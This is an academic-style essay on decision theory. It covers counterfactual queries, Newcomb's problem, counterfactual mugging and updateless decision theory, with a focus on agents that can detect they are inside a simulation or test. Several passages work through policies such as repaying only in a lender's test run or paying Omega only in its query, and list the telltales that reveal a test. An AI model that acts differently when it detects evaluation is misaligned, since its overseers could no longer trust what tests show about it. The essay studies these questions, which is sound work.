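# Agents that can tell they are in a counterfactual, and what they mean for decision theory

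## What a counterfactual query is, and how an agent could tell it is in one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. An agent is anything that takes in information and selects an action, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most procedures in the field rely on counterfactual queries, which are questions about what an agent would do, or what would happen, if some premise that may be false were true. A shopper makes such a query when they wonder what would happen if they bought the cheaper phone, and a lender makes one when it runs a copy of a borrower's software to see whether it would repay.

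The answer to a counterfactual query is useful only if the agent inside the query behaves as it would if the premise were true, but some agents may be able to tell that they are inside a query. A counterfactual-detecting agent, or detecting agent, can tell from its information, either with certainty or with some probability, that someone is running it or reasoning about it inside a counterfactual query. The term is not standard. Philosophers and computer scientists have separately encountered this problem in work on predictors, programs that prove theorems about themselves, exploration in learning, and imperfect recall.

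### Expected utility and two readings of "if"

The usual rule of choice is to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the rule with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he passes or fails, and concludes that he shouldn't study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose passing adds 10 to his utility, studying subtracts 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 = 3.

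Each result depends on the probability that the student passes if they take a given action, and the student will take only one of the two actions. Decision theories differ on what "if" means here.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) answers a counterfactual query with ordinary conditional probability. The probability of a state S given an act A is P(S & A) / P(A), and the best act is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. Causal decision theory (CDT) considers only the act's effects and holds everything else fixed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the causal method as surgery on a graph of causes and effects, in which one node represents the agent's act. One cuts the links to that node from its causes, sets the node to the act under study, and works out the effects downstream.

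The two readings give different answers when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Soares and Fallenstein give the case of two identical deterministic agents who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Under CDT, each agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperation, so the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and the agent defects whatever p is. On the evidential reading, one agent's cooperation makes it certain that the other cooperates too, so the agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperates. The two readings also give different answers in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice.

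Either theory can rank single acts or whole policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every input the agent might receive, such as "pay if the bill is genuine, otherwise refuse". Policies matter here because an agent that can tell it is in a counterfactual has one more kind of input its policy can respond to.

### Agents inside and outside their world

Counterfactual queries are harder for an agent that is part of the environment it is reasoning about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which for him is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold the whole function in his head, and he is not part of the game, so he can answer "What if I pressed the other button?" by evaluating the function at a different input. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve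 and has no such function. Her choice is part of the world she is reasoning about, which may also contain copies of her or other reasoners who are thinking about her.

An embedded agent such as Emmy is part of the world it reasons about, so its code and its choice are facts of that world. Soares and Fallenstein use a deterministic program in a deterministic environment to show the difficulty. The program will select exactly one action. To evaluate the others, it has to construct a world in which the program, a deterministic part of the environment, does something it does not actually do. Soares and Fallenstein hold that there is no satisfactory theory of how to construct such a world.

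### Where the queries come from

An agent that deliberates makes counterfactual queries about itself, such as "what if I did *a*?" The agent is both the asker and the subject of these queries, so the subject knows whatever the asker knows about its own habits.

Other queries come from outside the agent. A predictor forecasts the agent's choice, often by running a copy of the agent, and acts on the forecast. An engineer who wants to understand a program can do much the same with no stake in the result. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for doing this with trained agents in small grid worlds. One of these worlds has two rooms, each with a red and a green reward, and a gate to one of the rooms opens at random. Suppose an agent goes through the open gate and takes the red reward. To find out what it would have taken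 if the other gate had opened, the analyst uses the simulator to rewind the episode, change which gate opens, and run the agent again. Rewinding also restores the agent's earlier memory, so the agent can't find any trace of the first run during the second.

Déletang and colleagues also answered the question without running the agent. They trained two reference agents, one to like red and one to like green, and gave each type even odds. After the unknown agent took red, their model gave a probability of 0.996 that it was the red-loving type and 0.992 that it would have taken red behind the other gate. An agent cannot detect such a query because it receives no input from it. However, the answer depends entirely on the reference population, and Déletang and colleagues concede that without a suitable one the analyst cannot make a meaningful counterfactual claim.

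The remaining source is exploration, in which an agent takes an action with small probability, regardless of its estimated value, to learn what the action yields. The action really happens, but the agent treats the result of this forced action as the answer to the counterfactual question "what would I get if I chose this?"

### Faithful queries

We can model the agent in these cases as a function f(x, s), where x is the situation as described to it, and s is 1 if the description belongs to a query and 0 if it belongs to the real case. The query returns f(x, 1), but the asker wants to know f(x, 0). The query is faithful when the two are equal.

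In the lender example, let x be "a loan of 100 falls due". The borrower's program can repay or default. If the program cannot see s, it has two possible policies for x, always repay and always default, and the lender's test run reveals which one it has. If the program can see s, it can behave unfaithfully but doesn't have to, because it has four possible policies. Two of these ignore s and leave the query faithful. The other two are "repay in the test, default in reality" and the reverse, and under both of them the test run gives the lender the wrong answer.

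Writing f(x, 0) assumes that the function has a value at x even if x never occurs. This is reasonable for a fully specified program, because the code determines what it would output on an input it never receives, and someone can prove facts about that output without the input ever occurring. The objection that a function returns nothing unless someone calls it has more force when the premise concerns the agent's own action. If the code outputs *a* on some input, asking "What if the code output *b* on this input?" does not supply a different argument at which to evaluate the function.

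Game theory has a concept close to s. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) ask what happens when someone intervenes in a game from outside, and they distinguish two kinds of query. In a post-policy query, the players have already settled their policies when the intervention arrives, so they cannot adapt. In a pre-policy query, they learn of the intervention before they choose their policies. One answers a post-policy query by solving the original game and then applying the intervention, and a pre-policy query by applying the intervention and then solving the altered game.

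Their running example shows how much the answers can differ. A worker decides whether to go to university, and an automated system then decides whether to hire the worker. In one equilibrium of the game (a set of policies from which no player gains by changing policy alone), the worker never goes, and the system hires workers who don't go. Because the system never encounters a graduate, any probability of hiring one, from 0 to 1, is consistent with the equilibrium. Now suppose that a law forces the worker to attend. If the system's policy is already in place, it hires the worker with whatever probability that policy happened to assign to graduates. If the system knows of the law beforehand, it chooses its best response to a worker who always attends, which is to hire. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to arbitrarily complex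 interventions, removing the limits that earlier work had set on their timing.

A pre-policy query only partly resembles f(x, s), because its players react to a changed game and would react the same way if the change were real. If the law would be public knowledge, the asker should tell the hiring system about it to keep the query faithful. Knowing that the law is hypothetical is what spoils the query. The asker therefore has to convey the premise without revealing that it is hypothetical, which can be hard when the premise is strange.

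### Telltales

A telltale is any feature of the agent's input or knowledge that makes "I am in a query" more or less probable. Four sorts recur:

- a mark in the input, as when a lava tile suddenly appears beside an agent in a game where tiles never move;
- knowledge of one's own code or action, as when someone who knows that they will take a ten-dollar bill imagines taking the five instead;
- noticing that one has just done something almost impossible, as when a robot that practically always turns left finds that it has turned right;
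- knowledge of a fact that contradicts the premise, as when someone asks what the agent would do if a certain digit of pi were even, and the agent has already computed the digit and found it odd.

The lava tile comes from Déletang and colleagues, who mention it as a transition that an analyst could force but that the system would never take by itself. Causal surgery can leave a similar mark. It changes the act but not its causes, so anything in the edited world that can inspect both will find that they are inconsistent.

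Philosophers dispute whether a deliberating agent can have the knowledge in the second item. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that while I am making up my mind, I have no degree of belief about what I will do. James Joyce replied that a deliberator may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including their own acts, and that someone who regards themselves as free need not match those probabilities to the prior evidence about how they tend to behave. If Levi is right, an agent can't use this knowledge to detect a counterfactual while it is deliberating. His view looks harder to maintain for a program that can read its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian reasoning gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a given deterministic program outputs on a given input is a logical truth.

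A little doubt about the hardware only moves the agent from the second item to the third, without solving the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. Because the best action now has a nonzero probability, the agent can ask what would follow from taking it. But in the imagined case it infers that radiation has damaged it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. In the notation above, x is "I have just taken the best action" and f(x, 1) is "pay for a reset". An agent that had taken the action for good reasons would have kept its money.

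Most telltales make it more likely that the agent is in a query without proving it. Suppose a feature appears in nine out of ten queries and one out of ten real cases, and the agent starts with even odds. On seeing the feature, it should believe with probability 0.9 that it is in a query. If the borrower's program repays exactly when the feature is present, it repays in 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real loans. No policy based on this feature alone can produce a larger difference, because the difference in behaviour cannot exceed the difference in how often the feature appears. An asker who cannot remove a telltale can still reduce its effect by making it nearly as common in real cases as in tests.

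### What a detecting agent can do

An agent that can tell it is in a counterfactual can act differently there than it would in reality. The borrower has a motive to do so, because repaying in a test run costs no real money and may persuade the lender to make a real loan. The query is also unfaithful in the cosmic-ray case, even though the agent there has no motive to deceive and is only drawing a sensible conclusion from a strange observation.

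An agent that concludes it is in a counterfactual can carry on as if the premise were true. Gurkenglas, commenting on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), recommended this for an agent that infers from its own near-impossible act that it must be in a counterfactual simulation, because carrying on helps the version of itself that is running the simulation. This argument holds only if the two want the same thing, as they do in deliberation. A borrower simulated by a lender has no such reason to help the lender. Soares and Fallenstein reach similar behaviour with a different argument. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance acts as if it could not tell a real observation from a predictor's forecast of its response to that observation. This can benefit the agent even when the predictor is an adversary, because what the predictor does next depends on the forecast.

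A counterfactual query may also have no defined answer. If an EDT agent is certain that it will not do A, then P(A) = 0, and the formula for the probability of S given A becomes 0/0. This problem arises when someone answers the query by reasoning, not when a predictor runs a copy of the agent, since the copy will produce some output if it halts. Déletang and colleagues face the same problem when they force a transition that their system never makes. They solve it by assigning the transition a positive probability by hand, then estimating what follows from fresh runs. They can do this because they are outside the grid world, as Alexei is outside his game. CDT avoids the division because its formula doesn't use the probability of the act. But it needs a graph in which the agent's act is a single node that can be cut off from its causes. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description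 of an embedded agent would contain no such node, only the transistors or neurons that produce the act.

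## Predictors that run a copy of the agent: Newcomb's problem from 1969 onward

Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, knows that the predictor is usually right, and can no longer change what is in the boxes.

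Let R be the probability that the forecast is right. EDT values one-boxing at R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so it recommends one-boxing when R is above 0.5005. CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed. Whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone, so CDT recommends two-boxing at any R. Nozick, who favoured two-boxing, reported that people divide almost evenly on the answer, and that many on each side think the other side is silly.

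The usual statement of the problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecasts. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the right choice depends on the method. A predictor could sort people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecast whatever most people in the category have done before. Neal argues that this could work fairly well with present technology, and that someone facing such a predictor should take both boxes. But Neal thinks an accuracy of 0.9999 would require a detailed simulation of the person's thoughts, because a choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

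### The argument that the agent may be the copy

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, an online essay, describes the order of events when the predictor uses a simulation. The predictor scans the agent and starts a copy of it in front of simulated boxes. The copy is told that the predictor has already made its forecast, which is false in the copy's case. After the copy chooses, the predictor uses that choice to decide whether to fill the real box, and then the real agent faces the real boxes. All the causes run forward in time. The copy's choice has already determined what is in the real box, so the real agent's choice affects only which boxes it takes.

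If the copy is good, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. David Lewis came close to this point in 1979, when he wrote that the way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to "make a replica of me, put my replica in a replica of my predicament" and watch. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such predictors without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

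Neal may have been the first to draw the conclusion. A footnote in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) mentions a paper on the idea from about twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* had rejected. The computer scientist Aaronson published the argument in a blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, in November 2005, and a blogger called Count Iblis published it independently a month later. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) lists several later versions. The online essay's author learned of the earlier versions only when Neal pointed them out in the comments.

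Aaronson argues that a person can base the choice on anything in their mind. He imagines someone who is irritated by the predictor, remembers a patronising counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in a few words from that memory, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that can follow this train of thought could predict anything else about the person too, so Aaronson concludes that it must be running a simulation detailed enough to be literally a copy of them. The person can't tell whether they are the copy by pinching themselves, because the copy does the same.

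A commenter, Wolfgang, objected that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for that. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. It would then forecast one-boxing without running any copy, and the person could safely take both boxes. This objection seems right for people whose minds are made up. Aaronson's argument applies to a predictor that must be accurate however a person chooses. An agent will rarely be certain that it faces such a predictor, so it has to estimate the probability that it is the copy.

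### How probable it has to be

Let q be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose that the copy and the real agent both care only about the real payout. If the agent is the copy, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real box, whatever the real agent does later. If it is the real agent, one-boxing forgoes $1,000, whatever the copy did. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing is therefore

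q × 1,000,000 − (1 − q) × 1,000.

This is positive when q is greater than 1/1001. With q at one half, the advantage is $499,500, the figure Neal gives, as do Cooper and colleagues. The agent still chooses by ordinary CDT, but it now has self-locating uncertainty, which means being unsure which of several copies or moments one is, even when one knows the facts about the world. In the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, Neal compares this to knowing from family lore that one descends from a famous person but not whether one is the grandchild or the great-grandchild, a kind of ignorance that nobody thinks is a problem for CDT.

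EDT also recommends one-boxing here, and Neal calculates the margin as $999,000 × R. With an accurate predictor, this is about twice the CDT margin, because EDT also treats the agent's choice as evidence that its counterpart will one-box.

The value of q is less obvious when the predictor runs a copy only some of the time. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it runs a copy and follows the copy's choice, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. One agent faces the boxes on heads, and two do on tails. The halfing rule keeps the probability of tails at one half and splits it equally between the two agents, so q = 1/4. The rival thirding rule gives equal weight to each of the three possible agents, so q = 1/3. Both values are at least 250 times the threshold.

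The choice of rule matters only close to the threshold. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability m and otherwise fills the box at random, so that its accuracy is (1 + m)/2. Thirding gives q = m/(1 + m), which exceeds 1/1001 when m exceeds 0.001. The accuracy is then 0.5005, exactly the point at which EDT begins to recommend one-boxing. Halfing gives q = m/2, and the switch comes slightly later, at an accuracy of about 0.501. Under either rule, a causal reasoner who sees even one chance in a few hundred that the predictor runs copies has enough reason to one-box.

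Thirding agrees with EDT here because of a theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. They showed that when other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy only through exact copies, CDT with a generalised form of thirding can endorse the policy that looks best in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to more complicated forms of dependence, as long as they are continuous. When the dependence is discontinuous, they find cases in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes CDT agree with the best policy. Their framework does not let the agent's policy vary with the state it is in, so it excludes an agent that one-boxes as a copy and two-boxes in reality.

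The threshold also depends on a single copy determining the prediction. Neal considers a predictor that runs three copies and follows the majority. The agent's credence that it is a copy rises to 3/4, but a copy's choice affects the prediction only if the other two disagree. An agent that is certain the others will all make the same choice, whichever it is, therefore has no causal reason to one-box. In Neal's solution, every version of the agent randomises and one-boxes with a probability of about 0.99983. The expected payout is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always one-boxing.

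### A copy with no stake in the money

These calculations assume that the copy cares about money it will never hold. The predictor will presumably shut the copy down once it has chosen. If the copy cares only about what happens to itself, neither choice is better for it, and the $1,000,000 drops out of the calculation. This leaves −(1 − q) × 1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing at any q below 1. Neal accepts this but doubts that selfishness this narrow is coherent. It requires a concern for "me" that doesn't extend to people who closely resemble me, and since who I am changes from minute to minute, it would seem to rule out concern for my own future self as well.

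That reply is not very convincing. Many people care about themselves tomorrow but would not care in the same way about a duplicate, and decision theory normally takes an agent's preferences as given. Neal's better answer, from 2006, was that the agent might have intended to give the money to a worthy cause all along, in which case the copy and the real agent would want the same thing. It is also enough for the copy to care a little about the real agent. If the copy values each dollar the real agent receives at a fraction w of what the real agent would, and q is one half, CDT recommends one-boxing as long as w is above 0.001.

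Others state the assumption openly. Aaronson assumes that even a simulated person's goal is to maximise the real person's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here, but adds that anyone designing a utility-maximising agent would probably want to give it this goal.

Self-locating uncertainty does not change CDT's advice if the agents have no shared stake. In Soares and Fallenstein's case of two identical agents, an agent may not know which of the two it is. But if it cares only about its own payoff, it gains 1 by defecting whichever one it is, so CDT recommends defecting.

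### An agent that can tell

Now suppose that the agent can tell which one it is, perhaps because the simulated boxes cast no shadows. We'll keep the assumption that the copy cares about the real payout. The copy knows that its choice determines what goes in the real box, so under CDT it one-boxes. The real agent knows that the contents are settled, so it takes both. The agent has four possible policies, and this one pays the most:

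| Copy takes | Real agent takes | Payout | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | right |
| both | both | $1,000 | right |
| one box | both | $1,001,000 | wrong |
| both | one box | $0 | wrong |

An agent that uses its detection ability to get $1,001,000 is not facing Newcomb's problem, because the forecast about it is wrong and the problem stipulates a predictor that is very likely to be right. The $1,001,000 is therefore not evidence in favour of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

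The stipulation has to cover the particular agent, because a predictor can have an excellent record in general and still fail every time on one rare kind of agent. Neal ensures this by adding the condition that nothing the agent knows should rationally change its probability that the forecast is right, given its choice. An agent that can recognise simulated boxes violates this condition, because it knows when the boxes are real, and if it is then about to take both, it should be certain that the forecast was wrong.

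How hard it is to exclude such agents depends on whether they are digital computer programs or human beings. Neal points out that a predictor could copy a program's state exactly and run the copy in the same artificial environment. The forecast would be perfect if the program had no outside input, such as a video feed. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a human being. Neal thinks a close copy may be possible in principle, but expects that for some people it would often choose differently from the original. Those forecasts would fail even though the copy had not detected that it was a copy.

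### Partial detection

Suppose instead that the agent's test is unreliable. The copy notices a telltale with probability d, the real agent never does, and before looking the agent gives even odds to being either one. If it notices the telltale, it knows that it is the copy, and it one-boxes. If it notices nothing, the odds that it is the copy are (1 − d) to 1, and one-boxing is still better when

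(1 − d) × 1,000,000 > 1,000.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing in both cases unless d is at least 0.999. If an agent detects 99 out of 100 simulations and notices nothing, its credence that it is the copy is still about 0.0099, almost ten times the threshold. It one-boxes both as the copy and in reality, so the query is faithful even though the agent can usually tell when it is being simulated.

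When d rises above 0.999, the real agent abruptly switches to always taking both boxes, while the copy one-boxes whenever it notices the telltale. The predictor's accuracy falls from 100% to less than 0.1%. The expected payout is $1,000 + $1,000,000 × d, which is more than $1,000,000 exactly when d is above 0.999, so an agent choosing its policy in advance would switch at the same point.

The agent switches to taking both boxes only at a high detection rate because the prizes are so unequal. If the opaque box can hold only 100 times as much as the transparent one, the agent has to detect 99 per cent of simulations before it switches, and if the ratio is 10, it has to detect 90 per cent. Neal notes that writers sometimes use these smaller ratios.

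Evidence of being real has a more immediate effect than evidence of being a copy. Suppose the real agent notices a mark of reality with probability g and the copy never does. An agent that notices the mark knows it is real and takes both boxes. An agent that doesn't notice it is at least as likely to be the copy as not, so it one-boxes. The copy therefore always one-boxes, the opaque box is always full, and the forecast is wrong with probability g, however small g is. An accurate predictor should therefore worry more about features that only the real room has than about occasional glitches in the simulated one.

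### When the agent can see into the box

In another version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. Neal reports that supporters of EDT and of CDT widely agree on taking both boxes in this case, since the choice no longer tells the agent anything about the contents. Someone facing an opaque box can be in the same position if they know too much about the predictor's method. In a story Neal discusses, the predictor asks a contestant only one question, whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty.

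In this version, a predictor that simply tries to forecast the choice can't succeed with a person who would take both boxes on seeing $1,000,000 and one box on seeing nothing, because either forecast makes itself false. *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* uses a rule that avoids this. Its perfect predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw $1,000,000, and fills the box only if the agent would one-box.

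Suppose the predictor answers this question by showing a full box to a copy of the agent. If the agent is the kind that would take both boxes, the copy takes both, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. The real agent then sees an empty box and gets $1,000. Only the copy saw a full box, so an agent that sees a full box and takes both shows by that choice that it was in a query.

This makes it hard for CDT to recommend taking both boxes, at least to an agent that cares about the real payout. An agent that would one-box on seeing a full box sees a full box both as the copy and in reality, so its q is one half and it does better by one-boxing. An agent that is certain it will take both should conclude that it is the copy, and then one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 to the real agent. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* argues similarly that the possibility of being inside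 the predictor's simulation would lead both EDT and CDT agents to the policy that makes them rich.

An empty box, by contrast, proves under this rule that the agent is real, because the copy only ever sees a full one. Taking both is then harmless, since the predictor never tested that case. In the discussion of *“Fake Options” in Newcomb’s Problem*, one commenter says that an agent that has resolved to one-box should still do so when it sees an empty box, however it explains what it sees. The agent may suppose that it is hallucinating, that it is a simulation, or even that it is a "free-floating counterfactual" and doesn't exist, or it may suppose that the predictor has made a mistake. Another participant replied that it is important to change one's behaviour in response to new evidence. Under CDT, the explanation does matter. If the predictor has made a mistake, one-boxing loses $1,000.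 If the agent is a copy whose response to an empty box decides whether the real one gets filled, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000, and the threshold is again 1/1001.

People also disagree about what the statement "you see a full box" means. On a strict reading, "you" are the real agent and the predictor is perfect, so you will one-box, because a two-boxer would not see a full box. Only one action fits the description, which leaves nothing to decide. To make it a decision problem again, many people read the statement as "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". You can then take both boxes, but only in the simulation, and doing so leaves the real agent with $1,000.

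Supporters of the broader reading can write it as a short program. The agent is a function, the predictor calls it with the input "full", and the result determines what goes in the box. The program runs without contradiction for an agent that takes both boxes. Supporters of the strict reading can accept this and still object that the program doesn't settle what the original statement meant, because it allows a simulated observer where the statement mentioned a real one. A simulation only needs to choose as the agent would. It might differ from the agent in every other way, and an observer outside the set-up could tell them apart.

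The broader reading seems to describe the agent's evidence better, since an agent that can't tell whether it is real knows only that some version of it is seeing a full box. But this reading depends on the predictor running a copy that sees something. A predictor might instead prove what the agent's code outputs when the input is "full". If the output is "take both", the box stays empty, and no version of the agent, real or simulated, ever sees it full.

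## Updateless choice: ignoring the evidence about which branch is real, 2009 to 2018

A causal reasoner that thinks it might be the predictor's copy has a motive to one-box, but not if the predictor works out the agent's choice without running a copy. In 2009, contributors to the online forum LessWrong began to develop a justification for one-boxing that doesn't need the copy. On their view, an agent should choose the policy that looked best before it observed anything, and keep to it even after learning that the branch in which the policy benefits it is not the real one.

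### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, a predictor that never lies, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying seems only to lose $100. Nesov rules out the usual other reasons to pay. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so it can't have signed a contract that fines it for refusing, and it will never meet Omega again. Nesov also asks the reader to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so that no parallel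 self collects the $10,000.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. Paying causes nothing good, and once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of anything good either.

As in Newcomb's problem, CDT's answer can change if Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent that cares about the real payout. Under CDT, the agent should then pay if its credence that it is the copy is above 1/101. But Nesov says only that Omega can compute what the agent would do, and Omega might be able to do that without simulating anyone who hears about a coin.

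One commenter on Nesov's post defended paying without this assumption. Suppose Omega told you that it would have given you $10,000 if you hadn't refused to pay when it simulated you. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter objected that the coin has already landed, so the two outcomes are no longer equally likely.

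A symmetric version of the game makes refusing look worse. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. CDT still recommends refusing, because at the moment of choice the payment does not cause the reward.

### An agent that pays only in the query

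Now suppose that a detecting agent pays when it can tell that it is inside Omega's query and refuses when Omega really asks. If Omega believes the query, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| always refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| pay only in the query | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| pay only in reality | $0 | −$100 | −$50 |

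Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do if Omega really asked. In the earlier notation this is f(x, 0), but the query returned f(x, 1), which is different for the detecting agent. Nesov stipulates that Omega forecasts this correctly, so Omega would forecast a refusal and pay nothing on heads. The detecting agent would then average $0, like any other refuser. It can average $5,000, which is $50 more than the honest payer, only in a different game where Omega rewards agents for how they behave in a test.

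An error of this kind would be hard to notice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that receives $1,001,000 knows that the predictor was wrong. In counterfactual mugging, the forecast affects the payout only on heads, when Omega never asks for the money, so nobody finds out what the agent would have done. To check Omega's accuracy, someone would have to compare its forecasts with the answers it received when the coin landed tails.

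### Updateless decision theory, step by step

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed the first systematic remedy, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as a program S that knows its own code and receives an input X containing all its memories and observations. The program chooses its output as follows:

1. It starts with a list of programs that might describe the world, each with a prior probability.
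2. When it receives X, it considers each output Y that it could return.
3. For each Y, it works out how every program on the list would run if S returned Y on input X. This includes any point at which a predictor calculates S's response to X.
4. It averages the utilities of these runs, using the prior probabilities, and returns the Y with the highest average.

A Bayesian agent would also use X to rule out some of the programs and rescale the probabilities of the rest. UDT skips this step. In Dai's model of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. If Omega is accurate, an agent that pays on tails ends up with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. One that refuses has $100 either way, which is again $4,950 less on average. The agent still gives heads a weight of one half after hearing "tails".

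UDT still uses information. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that is drawn. After one red ball, the best answer is 4/9, as for a Bayesian. The branches in which the first ball was white never give the agent the input "one red ball so far", so they add the same amount to the value of every answer and don't affect the choice. UDT and updating can recommend different actions only when the outcome in one branch depends on how the agent would respond in another.

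Dai found a flaw in this procedure in 2010. Suppose two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, must each pick A or B, and each gets $10 if they pick differently. If they choose their outputs separately by the same reasoning, they may both pick A. The repaired version of UDT chooses a whole policy, such as "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact formula. Before looking at its input, the agent calculates for every policy f

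EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

The sum is over possible histories E of the world, where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows policy f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, then looks up what that policy does on the input it has received. By this stage, a telltale can affect which entry the agent looks up, but not how much weight it gives to each branch.

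### Why an updateless agent can still be unfaithful

An updating agent stops caring about the heads branch when it learns that heads didn't happen, and UDT prevents this. A UDT agent can still act differently in different circumstances, as a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out.

Suppose Omega runs its copy in a room without shadows and assumes the real agent would do whatever the copy does. The UDT agent can now choose different actions for rooms with and without shadows, so all four policies in the table are available. It chooses to pay only in the query, because that policy has the highest average payoff, $5,000. For the same reason, a UDT borrower that could recognise a lender's test and cared only about money would repay in the test and default in reality.

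The agent has a reason to be faithful if Omega might forecast its real behaviour despite the telltale. Let r be the probability that Omega does so. Paying only in the query is worth $5,000 × (1 − r), while always paying is worth $4,950, so the unfaithful policy is better only when r is below 0.01. If the agent's prior puts r at even 2 per cent, UDT recommends paying in both rooms.

Whether an updateless agent should pay therefore depends on its prior. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise to play Omega's game, it should have a policy of paying only if 4,950 × (1 − p) is more than 10,000 × p, or p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega turned up, since that would be updating. One reply was that a being with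 the opposite rule, which rewards payers, is about as likely as No-mega, so the two roughly cancel out. This seems reasonable, but it is a claim about the prior, and UDT includes no account of where the prior should come from.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

A September 2009 version of the game replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the digit is even. Omega says that if the digit had been odd, it would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid in the even case.

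An agent that can't compute the digit can treat it like a coin and give each parity a probability of one half. The problem is different if the agent can compute it. We can describe a world in which a coin landed the other way without contradicting ourselves, but the definition of pi fixes every digit, so a world in which this one is odd is impossible.

An agent can also detect a query by calculating the digit itself. Suppose Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the 10,001st digit, which is 5, were even. Omega runs a copy of the agent and tells it that the digit is even. The copy calculates that the digit is odd and concludes that it is in a query, where paying costs it nothing. When Omega asks about a digit that really is even, the agent's calculation confirms this, and the agent keeps its $100. This is the same as the $5,000 policy, except that the agent recognizes a query by arithmetic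 instead of by missing shadows.

In 2009, one participant in the discussions argued that an agent should use its calculation in much this way because it would win in both cases. The reply was that Omega is asking what the agent would do if the digit really were even, not what it does when it hears something false. If the digit were even, the agent's own calculation would have come out even too.

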